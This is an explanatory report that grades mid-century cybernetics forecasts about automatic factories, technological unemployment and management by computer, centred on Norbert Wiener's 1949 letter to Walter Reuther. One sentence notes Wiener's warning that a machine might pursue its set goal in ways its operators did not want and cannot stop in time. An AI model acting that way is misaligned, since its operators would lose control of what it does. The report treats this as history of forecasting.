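# How accurate were mid-century cybernetics forecasts about automation, control and social power?

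## Who the cybernetics writers were and what they expected

Cybernetics is the study of communication and control in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) chose the name in 1947 and made it famous with a book the following year. Over the next two decades, he and other writers who drew on the field forecast automatic factories, mass unemployment, management by computer, rule by whoever controlled the machines, and machines that would stop serving their operators' purposes. Most of these forecasts are now old enough to check against events. Their accuracy matters beyond history because several present-day warnings about artificial intelligence repeat them.

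### Feedback, from the gun to the factory

The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, which means using the measured result of an action to correct the next action. Wiener (1950) explained it in *The Human Use of Human Beings* with the example of a gun that must follow a moving target. When an operator orders the gun to swing to a certain angle, it gets there quickly in warm weather but lags in the cold, because the grease stiffens. Engineers therefore add a device that measures how far the gun is behind its ordered position and turns that difference into an extra push, so that the gun performs about equally well in any weather. If the push is too hard, the gun swings past its mark, the correction drags it back too far, and the swings may widen until the gun is useless.

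Feedback was in use before cybernetics, in the governors of nineteenth-century steam engines and in household thermostats. *The Birth of Cybernetics*, an essay from the Santa Fe Institute's press, traces the field's founding to Wiener and his colleagues applying one analysis to motors, animals and human intentions.

The Second World War pushed Wiener towards that step. Aircraft now flew so fast relative to shells that gunners had to aim where the plane would be when the shell arrived, and the aiming apparatus itself had to do the calculation. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out to predict the plane's path. Extending the path in a straight line fails once the pilot starts to dodge, but there are limits on how he can dodge. Too sharp a turn knocks him unconscious or breaks up the plane, and under fire he tends to fall back on his training. His past track therefore gives statistical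 information about where he will go next. Wiener and Bigelow wrote down the average squared error that a given prediction rule would make on such tracks, then found the rule that minimized it using the calculus of variations, the branch of mathematics that searches for a best function.

The project disappointed as a weapon. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener admitted that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify a special predictor for curved paths, although the government found other uses for the mathematics. The project's lasting contribution was a way of describing people in the same terms as machinery, which Wiener and Bigelow had to do because the gunner and the pilot were both parts of the system. They asked the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot when they reach for something, as a badly adjusted gun does. Rosenblueth answered at once that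 physicians call this condition purpose tremor and that it often goes with injury to the cerebellum. The three men published their argument in 1943, and Asaro notes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that historians often date the birth of the field to that year. Wiener later named the field after the Greek word for steersman, which is also the root of "governor".

The idea of the automatic factory came from combining this work with Wiener's other wartime interest, computing machines. In 1940 he had sent recommendations for a faster computer to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had led the development of computing machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Wiener proposed a digital machine that would use electronic tubes and binary arithmetic, store its own data, and run from input to result without human intervention. The proposal had too low a priority for immediate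 work, but by 1947 several American centres were building machines along those lines. Wiener saw that the input to such a computer could be the reading of a photoelectric cell or a thermometer instead of a column of figures, and that the output could be the movement of a motor. Strain gauges on the motor would measure what it had actually done, and the computer would correct the next movement. Wiener called the computer "an ideal central nervous system" for automatic control, because the kind of feedback loop that steadied a gun could in principle run a factory.

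He concluded that how soon factories could run without human hands depended only on people's willingness to put in the kind of engineering effort that had gone into radar during the war. He was describing automation, which means having machines sense, decide and act in work that people did before. He based his conclusion on the parts already available, so it addressed what engineers could build much more than what a factory owner would find worth buying.

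### Wiener finds an audience

Wiener first became famous as a child. Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener* describes a 1906 cutting from the *New York World* that presented him, at eleven, as "The Most Remarkable Boy in the World". He took his Harvard doctorate at nineteen and joined MIT in 1919. As an adult, he was known mainly among mathematicians until *Cybernetics* appeared.

When the book appeared, many people feared that returning troops would bring back the unemployment of the 1930s. About twelve million Americans had been in uniform in 1945, and most of them went home within two years. The Cold War kept scientists working with the military, and the first commercial computers were about to go on sale. The atomic bombings of Japan had led Wiener to resolve to have nothing more to do with government or industry and to spend much of his time educating the public about new technologies,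 according to an essay in The New York Review of Books.

In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in which Wiener refused to share a paper he had written for the National Defense Research Committee during the war. A research scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company had asked him for it. Wiener argued that guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that anyone who spreads knowledge of a weapon makes it practically certain that somebody will use it. He conceded that his refusal was a gesture, since the paper belonged to the government and the company could get it with enough effort. He added that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

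Wiener took a different line on automatic machinery. He wrote in *Cybernetics* that scientists could not suppress it, because their silence would only leave the subject to the least responsible engineers. The best they could do, he thought, was make sure that a large public understood where the work was heading. This is why so many of his forecasts are warnings about what could happen, meant to get people to prevent it. He talked to one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of American unions, who listened sympathetically but got no further with the matter than he did. He tried again in 1949 with a letter to Walter Reuther, the president of the car workers' union.

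Businessmen were more receptive. Around 1950 Wiener was guest of honour at a Manhattan dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management, where he gave what Time magazine called his standard warning, that automatic factories might come too quickly for society to absorb the people they replaced. He thought this very likely if a third world war broke out, because machines would replace the men taken by the armed services and would still be doing their jobs afterwards. Earlier audiences had laughed at such talk, but this one had just heard a vice-president of Remington Rand, the office-machine company, describe UNIVAC, a computer that could work out a complicated payroll for 10,000 employees in 40 minutes.

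The vice-president expected a gradual and harmless change, but Luther Gulick, president of the Institute of Public Administration, was less sure. He told the diners that machines could replace 78.4% of the men in factories with more than 100 workers and 16.5% of office staff, and that about 7.5 million workers would lose their jobs to machines within ten years.

Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction to a 1989 reissue of Wiener's 1950 book, recalls that most of Wiener's fellow scientists regarded him as an eccentric outside pure mathematics, and that his open refusal to do military work offended or embarrassed them. Heims also points out that the second edition, from 1954, is less political and less blunt than the first, so quotations from the book need the year of the edition.

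In 1949 Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of *The New York Times*, asked Wiener to describe what the ultimate machine age was likely to be. Markel disliked the first draft and Wiener rewrote it, but the newspaper did not run the piece at the time. According to Monoskop's *Norbert Wiener*, a page in an online archive, the independent scholar Anders Fernstedt found the manuscript in the MIT archives in December 2012 while researching the philosopher Karl Popper, and the *Times* published it in May 2013. The surviving third version of *The Machine Age* (1949) is eight pages long. It is useful for grading forecasts because no newspaper reader of 1949 could have acted on it, and Wiener had no occasion to trim it later in the light of events.

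### The other forecasters

Of the other writers whose forecasts this report assesses, only Stafford Beer (1926–2002) was a cyberneticist in the strict sense, someone who worked on the theory of control itself. He was a British management scientist with a background in the steel industry. In *Cybernetics and Management* (1959), he treated the company as an organism that has to regulate itself. In the early 1970s he helped Chile's government design a computer-aided system for running its nationalised industries.

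Père Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican, was an early and alarmed interpreter of cybernetics. Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique* gives his dates as 1907 to 1987 and describes a religious scholar trained in mathematical logic who later became a dean of philosophy in Paris. He reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. His review introduced the phrase *machine à gouverner* for a computing system that predicts a population's behaviour and steers it for the state.

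Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts Dubarle's article among the very first reactions to Wiener's book in the general press. He stresses that Dubarle had little to go on, because the world had hardly any working computers and France had none. Dubarle grasped that the new machines would handle every kind of information as well as numbers. By Triclot's account, he missed the idea of the universal machine, a single device that can do any of these jobs when given a different program. Dubarle joined France's first cybernetics society when it formed in 1950, so he was closer to the field than most of the people who borrowed from it.

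The American social scientist Donald Michael coined "cybernation" from Wiener's "cybernetics" and credited him for it. In *Cybernation*, Michael (1962) used the word to cover both automation, by which he meant machines that do sensing and motor tasks, and computers, which do logical and decision-making tasks. In this report to the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a research institute in Santa Barbara, California, he listed his assumptions about the following "twenty years or so", which was unusual for the period. He assumed, among other things, that international relations would stay much as they were and that arms industries would go on supporting a major share of the economy.

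On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of 26 people, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the student activist Tom Hayden and Michael Harrington, who wrote about poverty. Very few of them had any technical connection with cybernetics. They described three simultaneous revolutions, in cybernation, weapons and human rights, but wrote mostly about cybernation, which they defined as the combination of the computer with "the automated self-regulating machine". A presidential assistant replied within weeks that the administration was already fighting poverty and had asked Congress for a commission on technological change.

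Herbert Simon (1916–2001) was less closely tied to cybernetics. Trained as a political scientist, he taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, helped to write some of the first artificial intelligence programs, and later won the Nobel prize in economics. In the early 1950s he used the mathematics of feedback to study production control, but his forecasts rest mainly on his own work on how people and computers solve problems. They are especially useful because he expected a great deal from the machines and still rejected the prediction of mass unemployment. Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, two American business-school professors, had less to do with cybernetics than anyone else on the list. In their 1958 *Harvard Business Review* article, "Management in the 1980's", they committed themselves to a specific decade more openly than most forecasters of the time.

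These writers were not independent of one another. Dubarle was reviewing Wiener, and Michael quoted him at length. The Ad Hoc Committee adopted Michael's term "cybernation", and its pamphlet gives the same Santa Barbara post-office box as the institute that published Michael's report. When several of them agree, they may be repeating a single opinion.

Anthony J. Wiener, who wrote *The Year 2000* (1967) with the strategist Herman Kahn, is a different person from Norbert Wiener, who died three years before the book came out. None of the book's forecasts are Norbert Wiener's.

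### Five groups of forecasts

The forecasts fall into five groups. Some are about technology, and predict whether and how soon the automatic factory and machines that learn or reason would arrive. Many more are about jobs and wages. Wiener, Michael and the Ad Hoc Committee feared technological unemployment, meaning lasting joblessness across the economy and not just the loss of particular jobs. Simon, Leavitt and Whisler, Beer, and Michael wrote about management and which decisions computers would take over or change.

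Dubarle worried about political control by the state. Wiener feared that the new science would concentrate power, which he thought always ends up with the most unscrupulous, and he saw only "a very slight hope" that its benefits would outweigh this. The last group of forecasts concerns loss of operator control, in which a machine pursues its set goal in ways its operators did not want and cannot stop in time. Michael was already quoting Wiener on this danger in 1962. The main evidence then was a checkers program that could beat the man who wrote it after ten to twenty hours of practice.

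## Turning old statements into claims that can be graded

Grading old forecasts means finding the statements that events could have contradicted and deciding what would count as a contradiction. It is hard to imagine an event that would disprove Wiener's "very slight hope" that the good in the new science would outweigh the concentration of power. His guesses about unemployment are easier to grade because he attached years to them. The work has five steps: choosing the texts, sorting the statements in them, writing down what each one commits its author to, grading it, and setting aside whatever is too vague to grade.

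The choices at each step can change the result greatly. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions have come true. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis backed that figure with a count of 115 correct predictions out of 147, plus 12 he called "essentially correct" because they were off by a year or two. Luu, who has assessed the records of well-known futurists, graded the list that Diamandis cited and got 7%. Leniency about dates explains little of the gap, since the 115 alone make 78%. The two graders mostly disagreed about whether the predicted things had happened as described.

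### Whether coming true is the right test

In "Can Social Predictions Be Evaluated?", published in the 1967 *Daedalus* issue *Toward the Year 2000*, the sociologist Fred Charles Iklé doubted that checking whether a forecast came true was enough. Plenty of trivial, useless or even harmful predictions come true, he argued, so a grader also has to ask what a prediction is for. In a guessing game, such as a bet on the next election, the subject hardly matters, and the game cannot end until somebody turns out to be right. What Iklé called a guiding prediction helps people choose among courses of action by describing the consequences of each, and it can do so even if nobody ever checks it.

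People often can't find out how a different choice would have turned out. An investor who buys Chrysler shares can later look up how Ford shares did, but a driver who buys a Chrysler car never finds out how the Ford would have run. Iklé thought the investor's position was rare. Society takes only one course, so nobody can observe the results of the others. He therefore defined the better of two sets of predictions as the one that leaves people with a future they like more after they follow it, and he admitted that this comparison is usually hard to make even with hindsight.

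By that standard, Wiener's warnings could have been good guidance even if nothing he described ever happened. Accuracy still matters, because people who act on a warning waste money and effort if the danger was never there. Wiener's admirers also credit him with foresight. Steve Heims, in the 1989 introduction to Wiener's book, judged the tenor of his comments on technology and society to be "on the whole prophetic", which is a claim about accuracy that we can check against the record.

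### Choosing the texts

People tend to revive old forecasts when they look topical. The website Afflictor reprinted a *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* story from August 1950 about Wiener's robot factories, commenting that his vision "never was realized–until maybe now". Collections of famous blunders have the opposite bias, toward forecasts that failed. Starting from either kind of collection partly decides the result, so a grader has to choose the texts before looking at the outcomes.

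One way to avoid cherry-picking is to grade a complete list that the forecasters drew up themselves. In 2002, Richard Albright graded the 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by the year 2000. He therefore didn't choose which forecasts to include, but few of the cybernetics writers left such lists. Luu began with forecasters from an outside source, Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. When all of them did badly, Luu added some better forecasters from memory for comparison and acknowledged that this introduced bias.

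For the cybernetics writers, the most workable rule is to choose people for their part in the debate and then grade every checkable forecast in the chosen text, including the dull ones. Some selection bias remains, because anyone choosing in 2026 knows something of what happened, and famous texts are easier to find. Wiener's unprinted newspaper article of 1949 and his private letter to Reuther offer a partial check, since neither could have become famous at the time.

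### Sorting the statements

Dated forecasts are the simplest kind to grade. In an April 1937 poll that Iklé mentions, 62% of respondents in the New York area expected another great European war to start between 1939 and 1945. A grader can check the event, the place and the years. A grader can mark a conditional forecast only when its condition holds. Warnings, such as Wiener's to the unions, are a third kind.

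The remaining kind of statement is a claim about how something works. Wiener told Reuther that any labour competing with slave labour, "whether the slaves are human or mechanical", must accept slave conditions. This is close to true by definition, though it sounds like a forecast of falling wages. If a machine does a job for a dollar an hour, no employer who can get the machine will pay a person two dollars for the same job. Iklé pointed out that some predictions are certain because they follow from their own premises, and he valued them as guidance. But they don't show foresight, because they cannot fail. Wiener also assumed, without saying so, that workers would keep competing with the machine instead of moving to work it could not do, and that assumption could have been wrong.

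Some authors denied that they were forecasting. Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrote that their book did not attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, yet they also expected to agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list of innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, took the disclaimer to apply to the book's broad scenarios and treated the list as predictions. That seems right, because a general disclaimer in a preface should not exempt a specific statement about what will happen from grading, though any hedge within the statement is part of the claim.

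### Writing down what would count

The next step is to write down the quantity, the place, the date and any condition before looking up the outcome. The quantity is the hardest of these to define. Time's *Come the Revolution* reported Luther Gulick's forecast that 7.5 million workers would be replaced in ten years. The forecast has a number, a country and a date, but "replaced" could mean that people were left without work or that machines took over their jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1932 to date* puts total unemployment in 1960 at 3.9 million. If Gulick meant people left without work, his figure was about twice the number of Americans unemployed for any reason. If he meant jobs taken over by machines, the unemployment count cannot test the forecast, because it excludes displaced workers who found other jobs.

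Experts of the time had the same difficulty. Iklé cites a committee on technological change whose 1964 report left open how to measure such change and whether anyone could define automation in a usable way.

A forecast without a date is hard to grade because its author can always say that the event has not happened yet. A grader could use a date from elsewhere in the author's work, but only if it refers to the same event. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener gave the new tools ten to twenty years "to come into their own". In the letter to Reuther, he gave the same span for a "critical situation". Factories could have adopted the tools on time without any crisis, so neither date can be used for the other forecast. When no date fits, the fair course is to check whether the change had happened by 2026 and leave the timing ungraded.

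### Three marks instead of one

Albright asked eight experts to rate each of the 100 forecasts on a five-point scale. A score of 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 ("Okay") a good prediction that had come true, 3 "Not Yet", 4 wrong, and 5 that the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. Using a panel meant the result didn't depend on one person's opinion. But the scale combines whether a prediction came true with how impressive it was, and "Not Yet" is an odd score for a forecast that named the year 2000.

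Grading direction, size and date separately avoids this. Direction records whether the change came at all, even if it was late or small. Size records whether it was as large as the author stated, and date records whether it came when the author stated. Each mark is a hit, a partial hit or a miss. Size earns a partial hit if the change reached at least half the stated size. Date earns one if the change came late, but by no more than the time the author originally allowed. These cut-offs are arbitrary, so they must stay the same for every author.

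If the author gave no size or no date, that mark stays blank. If the predicted change never came, every mark that isn't blank is a miss. One error can therefore count three times, but if it counted only once, a forecaster who was wrong about everything would get one miss, while one who got the direction right but the size and date wrong would get two.

Some claims are too vague to grade. Albright's judges agreed readily about "direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers" but split over forecasts such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. Luu did not score the trend-watcher John Naisbitt's predictions because they were too vague, or most of the futurist Jacque Fresco's because they concerned the far future. A practical test is to grade a claim under each reasonable reading and set it aside if the grades differ. Excluding vague claims favours cautious writers, who avoid misses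 by being vague, so a fair tally also records how many claims were set aside.

A hit rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. Luu scored the economist Bryan Caplan at 100%, largely because Caplan makes very conservative predictions and takes the other side of rash bets. Muehlhauser complains that nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely each innovation on the Kahn and Wiener list was, so it is hard to know which successes were surprising. For the cybernetics writers, the nearest substitute for such expert estimates is a rival forecast from the same years.

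### Warnings that work and authors who revise

People issue warnings to change what others do, so a successful warning can look like a failed forecast. Grading every warning as a plain forecast therefore marks down the ones that worked, but exempting them all means that no one who warns of disaster can be wrong.

In principle, a forecaster can allow for the audience's reaction. Iklé credits Herbert Simon with showing how to do this for elections. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and each point above 50% in a published forecast moves half a point of support to the underdog. If a pollster publishes a forecast of p%, the candidate will get 60 − 0.5(p − 50) percent. Publishing 60% would reduce the result to 55%, making the forecast wrong. The forecast is correct only if p = 60 − 0.5(p − 50), which gives a p of about 56.7.

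The method requires knowing how strongly people react, and Iklé warned that forecasters often lack the data. For Wiener's warnings, a grader would need to know how far unions, firms and governments changed course because of them, and how much unemployment those changes prevented. Without such figures, anyone who says the warning worked should have to name someone who acted against the danger and show that the action came early enough and was large enough to matter. Their case is stronger if things went badly where nobody acted.

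An author can also soften a claim in a revised edition after seeing how events are going. The *Eagle* quoted the first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* the week before it came out. Wiener estimated ten or twenty years for the new tools, barring violent political change or another great war, and said the resulting depression could make that of the 1930s look like a "pleasant joke". Both statements are still in the 1954 edition, where Wiener added that developments since 1950 had convinced him he was right about the automatic factory.

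Wiener did change the tone. The *Eagle* reported that he spoke of a possible "decade or more of ruin and despair". In the corresponding 1954 passage, he described a transitional period of "disastrous confusion" and did not say how long it would last. He also added an account of two large meetings with business managers whose sense of social obligation had delighted him, and wrote that he no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic" as before.

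The earliest dated version of a forecast should set its deadline, even though a later edition arguably records the author's considered view. Repeating "ten to twenty years" in 1954 silently moves the deadline from 1970 to 1974, and further reprints could postpone it indefinitely. The grader should note any later softening beside the original forecast. Wiener softened how he felt about the outcome more than what he expected to happen.

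### Wiener's letter to Walter Reuther

Wiener wrote to Reuther on 13 August 1949, after a leading industrial corporation had asked him whether it should start making automatic control mechanisms. He had turned the company down and wanted the car workers' union to act before somebody else advised the company. He suggested that the union could help produce the machines and secure the profits for labour, or suppress the idea completely, and he promised to back either policy.

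The letter is therefore a warning, but Wiener also committed himself to two claims about unemployment. He guessed that a crisis was "bound to arise under any condition" and put it ten to twenty years away. Since he thought the crisis inevitable, the most natural reading is that he was unsure only of the date. "Under any condition" probably means with or without a war, because he turned to war in the same sentence. If war made it immediately necessary to replace mobilised workers, he wrote, a concentrated effort "might well lead to large scale industrial unemployment within two years".

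The ten to twenty years ran from August 1959 to August 1969. Wiener gave no figure for a critical situation, but he used the 1930s as his yardstick in the book that he was about to publish. These are the annual US unemployment rates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics:

| Period | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1932–1939 | 14.3% (1937) | 24.9% (1933) |
| 1949–1953 | 2.9% (1953) | 5.9% (1949) |
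| 1954–1958 | 4.1% (1956) | 6.8% (1958) |
| 1959–1969 | 3.5% (1969) | 6.7% (1961) |

The figures for the 1930s include people aged 14 and over, while the later ones start at 16. This makes no visible difference in 1947, when both methods give 3.9%.

Unemployment in the forecast period averaged about 4.8%, which was lower than in the year Wiener wrote. It peaked at less than half the rate of the best year shown for the 1930s. Even a much gentler standard, such as twice the 1949 rate, would require almost 12%. Employment grew by about 13 million between 1959 and 1969. Although "critical situation" is vague, the claim fails on every reasonable reading in terms of national unemployment. It also fails if the period is extended to 1995, since the highest annual rate up to then was 9.7%, in the deep recession of 1982.

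Wiener would have disagreed. In the preface to his last book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural" and had become a vital difficulty of modern society. The national unemployment rate that year was 5.2%, so his verdict also shows why authors should not grade their own forecasts. Public alarm about automation was widespread in the early 1960s, and if "critical situation" meant alarm, he could claim to have been right. But the preceding sentence in his letter is about disastrous unemployment, which makes that reading strained.

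The letter probably did not prevent the crisis, since the union did not go into the computer business and nobody suppressed the machines. In the same issue of Daedalus as Iklé's essay, Kahn and Anthony Wiener credited part of the postwar growth to governments' increasing skill in managing their economies. That skill may well have held unemployment down, but Norbert Wiener had not asked for such management. The Remington Rand vice-president who expected gradual change had computers to sell, but on unemployment his forecast proved much more accurate over the next twenty years than Norbert Wiener's.

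The claim about war depends on whether the Korean War, which began in June 1950, met Wiener's condition. It arguably did. American soldiers fought a large infantry war, which China entered in late 1950, and Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show the mobilisation. The civilian population aged 16 and over, which had been growing by roughly a million a year, shrank by almost 400,000 between 1950 and 1951. By 1952 it was about 1.7 million below where its earlier growth would have put it.

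The Korean War mobilised far fewer people than the Second World War, after which the civilian population grew by nine million in a single year. Employers also managed to find workers during the Korean War, with civilian employment rising from 58.9 million in 1950 to 60.3 million in 1952. Replacing mobilised workers with machines therefore never became the "immediate necessity" that Wiener had specified. There was also no concentrated programme to build automatic factories comparable to the wartime work on radar. Wiener had expected such a programme to turn mobilisation into unemployment.

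Wiener's other statements suggest that he had a bigger war in mind. At the dinner he spoke of a third world war. In the 1954 edition of his book, published after the Korean armistice, he still treated the decisive war as a future possibility, one with "a major power like Russia". This is good evidence of what he meant, but it is not conclusive, because Heims notes that Wiener did not concern himself much with the revision. The Vietnam War fits the condition less well than Korea does, since the civilian labour force grew by more than six million between 1965 and 1969.

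Korea therefore met the condition only in part. Treating it as fully met would hold Wiener to something he did not quite say, and the letter gives no way to scale the forecast down to a smaller rise in unemployment. The fairest course is to leave the forecast ungraded and record how it would have done. Unemployment was about 3% two years after the war began. If the two years instead start with the armistice in July 1953, on the theory that machines would keep the soldiers' jobs, unemployment rose to 5.5% in 1954 and fell back to 4.4% in 1955. The forecast would have failed either way, although "might well" means that one failure would count only moderately against it.

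| Claim in the letter | Condition | Direction | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A critical situation through unemployment in ten to twenty years | None | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Large-scale industrial unemployment within two years of wartime labour replacement | Partly met by Korea | No mark | No mark | No mark |

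## Did the automatic factory and the thinking machine arrive on time?

Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment depended on a technical forecast that factories would soon be able to run with almost no workers. He described the machinery most fully in chapter 9 of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, using a car factory as his example. Other writers went further and forecast machines that would do the thinking of a manager or a mathematician.

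### Wiener's factory, part by part

A high-speed computer at the centre of Wiener's car factory controls the sequence of operations. It follows a program, which Wiener called a "taping" because engineers of the time fed programs in on tape. The engineer can fix the whole tape beforehand, or the computer can make a new tape or change the old one according to what happens on the line. Wiener thought this second process was related to learning.

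The computer gets its information from "sense organs" such as photoelectric cells, thermometers and gauges that measure the thickness of a sheet of paper. Instrument companies already made these for factories that people controlled by hand. The apparatus needed to turn each reading into digits also existed.

Effectors then do the physical work. Valve-turning motors and electric clutches were familiar, but Wiener admitted that engineers would still have to invent others to do what the human hand does with the help of the eye. For car frames, he suggested avoiding this problem by leaving a few smooth metal lugs on each frame as reference points. A photoelectric device detects spots of paint and brings the drill or riveter close to the right place, and the tool then moves up against the lugs until it is in firm contact. The machine does not need to recognise a car frame, provided that the paint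 and the lugs are in their expected positions.

The sensors also measure the result of each operation, so the computer can use feedback to correct the next one. The same computer checks samples of the output for quality and takes over most of the cost accounting.

Parts of the automatic factory were already running. Wiener pointed to canneries, steel-rolling mills and oil-cracking plants, which used similar automatic controls. By the end of 1953, Buick had engine lines that did all the machining without production workers. Time's *The Brain Builders*, an article from the 1950s, described an Army plant in Kansas where an automatically controlled line made 2,400 shell fuses an hour. The article was enthusiastic about automation but called total automation "a long step away".

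### The tools came late, but not very late

In 1950 Wiener first estimated that the new tools would take ten to twenty years to come into their own, so his deadline is 1970. He did not say how to tell when they had. Factories that make separate parts and assemble them are a fairer test than refineries and chemical works, which he already counted as largely automatic. Those industries would be the easiest test to pass, since the first plants put computers in charge of whole processes around 1960 and many more followed during the decade.

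The first industrial robot arrived nine or eleven years after Wiener's forecast, well within his limits. George Devol applied for a patent on a programmable arm in 1954. Smithsonian magazine places the arm, called Unimate, at work in a General Motors plant in 1959, but The Henry Ford's museum record is titled *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*. The arm weighed 4,000 pounds, cost $25,000 and unloaded a die-casting press. Cheaper machines made simpler movements. Michael mentioned the $2,500 TransfeRobot, which oiled clock bearings at one company and fed steering parts to a press in a car plant.

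A single robot arm beside a press was far from an automatic factory, and two later inventions did more to bring computer control to ordinary production lines. In 1968 General Motors asked for an electronic replacement for the relay panels that ran its lines. Electricians had to rewire these panels whenever the process changed. The first programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer, followed in 1969. It read switches and sensors and turned motors on and off according to a stored program, which is very close to what Wiener had described. In 1971 Intel began selling the first commercial microprocessor, a computer's central processor on a single chip. Over the following decade, manufacturers built such chips into controllers, machine tools and robots.

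By about 1980, a company setting up a new production line would normally have considered this equipment first. That date is a judgement, and 1975 or 1985 would also be defensible. Using 1980, the actual wait was 30 years, against the 20 that Wiener allowed. The delay ratio, which is the actual wait divided by the allowed wait, is therefore 1.5. Under the rule for partial hits, a ratio above 2 is a miss on date.

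Wiener also predicted that another great war would bring the automatic age into full swing in less than five years. The war he had in mind never came, so the prediction can't be judged.

### Cheap computers and expensive programs

Wiener correctly predicted that computers would get cheaper, and his reasoning was sound. The big machines of the early 1950s cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but he saw that much of this paid for design work, since practically every machine was a new model. He thought the price would fall to tens of thousands if a manufacturer settled on one model and made tens of machines, and that a smaller computer, good enough to control a factory, would probably cost "no more than a few thousand dollars". He also noticed that a computer contains many copies of the same few parts, so making even a few dozen computers would mean mass-producing the parts.

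The PDP-8, a popular small computer that went on sale in 1965, cost $18,000. By 1970 several companies were selling small computers for under $10,000, and the microprocessor then pushed prices far below Wiener's figure. His argument about repeated parts applied to chip-making much more strongly than he could have expected. He gave no date for the price, so his forecast can be judged only on direction and size, and it was right on both.

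He was wrong about the cost of programming. Taping, or programming, the machines was skilled work, he wrote, but it was "largely or entirely a once-for-all job", and its cost would matter little once spread over a factory's enormous output. That holds for a plant that makes the same thing for years, but car makers change their models, and General Motors wanted a programmable controller because its lines kept changing. Programming is still expensive enough to limit the use of robots. In September 2026, the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* listed easier programming and system integration among the factors lowering costs and opening up new uses.

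The same assumption made Wiener too cautious elsewhere. He did not expect machines that replace judgement to come into use in "the corner grocery, or in the corner garage". He thought these businesses were too small to bear the capital cost, or their work so varied that almost every job would need a new tape. Today a small shop's till can track stock and suggest what to reorder, and a mechanic can read a car's fault codes with a cheap scanner. Wiener assumed a specialist would write each program for one factory, but software companies now write a program once and sell it to many shops, so the cost per shop is very low.

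### The factory without employees

In his letter to Reuther, Wiener wrote that the new apparatus would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees", and gave the automatic car assembly line as an example. He did not say when. Some factories do run without employees, at least for long stretches of the day. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Fanuc was machining parts overnight in an unattended plant near Mount Fuji, although people assembled the parts during the day. Since 2001 it has run a factory where robots make other robots and can go for weeks unsupervised.

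The car assembly line has been much harder to automate. Wiener chose it because it employed more labour than any other part of the factory. He was right that the car industry would adopt robots early, and robots now do most of the welding and painting in a modern plant. People still do most of the final assembly, fitting the wiring, seats, trim and glass. Volkswagen built a heavily automated assembly hall at Wolfsburg in the early 1980s, but machines did only about a quarter of the work there. In 2018 Elon Musk admitted that Tesla had automated its car production too much. The United States still had roughly two million assemblers and fabricators of all kinds in the mid-2020s. Wiener correctly predicted that the line would become more automatic, but he overestimated how much of it would.

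### Why seeing and handling were harder than logic

In an unprinted newspaper article of 1949, Wiener wrote that machines could do whatever people can do "in a clear and intelligible way" (extracted in Afflictor's *If We Can Do Anything In A Clear And Intelligible Way*). This principle is reasonable but leaves out a great deal of factory work. A worker who takes a bolt from a bin cannot explain how he recognises it or how he knows how hard to grip. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, quoted Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser of MIT, who wrote that when someone picks out a pattern, the basis on which he does it is often "unknown even to himself". In such cases, a programmer has no rule to write down for a machine.

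Logic is the opposite case, because logicians had written down its rules before computers existed. A program could therefore prove theorems in elementary logic by 1956, while picking mixed parts out of a bin was still a research problem decades later. The consequence was already visible in 1960, when Licklider, an American psychologist and computer scientist, observed in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that the human operators in some large computer-centred systems mainly did what had proved infeasible to automate.

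An engineer can cope with unpredictable surroundings by making the machine more adaptable or by making the surroundings simpler, an idea that Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, takes from a 1960 essay by Herbert Simon. Factories can often simplify the surroundings. Langlois gives the example of a locomotive, which works superbly, but only after somebody has prepared the ground and laid the track. Wiener's lugs and spots of paint simplify the drill's task in the same way. Michael thought architects would redesign houses so that nobody had to lay bricks, and nobody would need an automatic bricklayer. Electronics companies had already done something similar by printing circuits instead of inventing machines to wire them. Electronic products suit robots well. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026),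 China's electrical and electronics industry installed 96,400 industrial robots in 2025, against 78,900 in its car industry.

Simplifying a robot's surroundings is expensive when the parts it handles are flexible. Cables and carpets never lie in quite the same position twice, and a fitter has to work them into awkward corners of a car body by feel. For much of this work, paying people has remained cheaper than buying the fixtures and sensors a robot would need.

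This is also why Wiener's statement that the sensing problem was "already effectively solved" is hard to grade. He was right about sensing temperature or thickness, but wrong about sight by more than half a century, and the International Federation of Robotics still lists machine vision among the advances extending what robots can do. However, Wiener had put the eye-guided hand among the things still to be invented, so his statement could be read as excluding sight. Since both readings are reasonable and lead to different grades, the claim has to be set aside.

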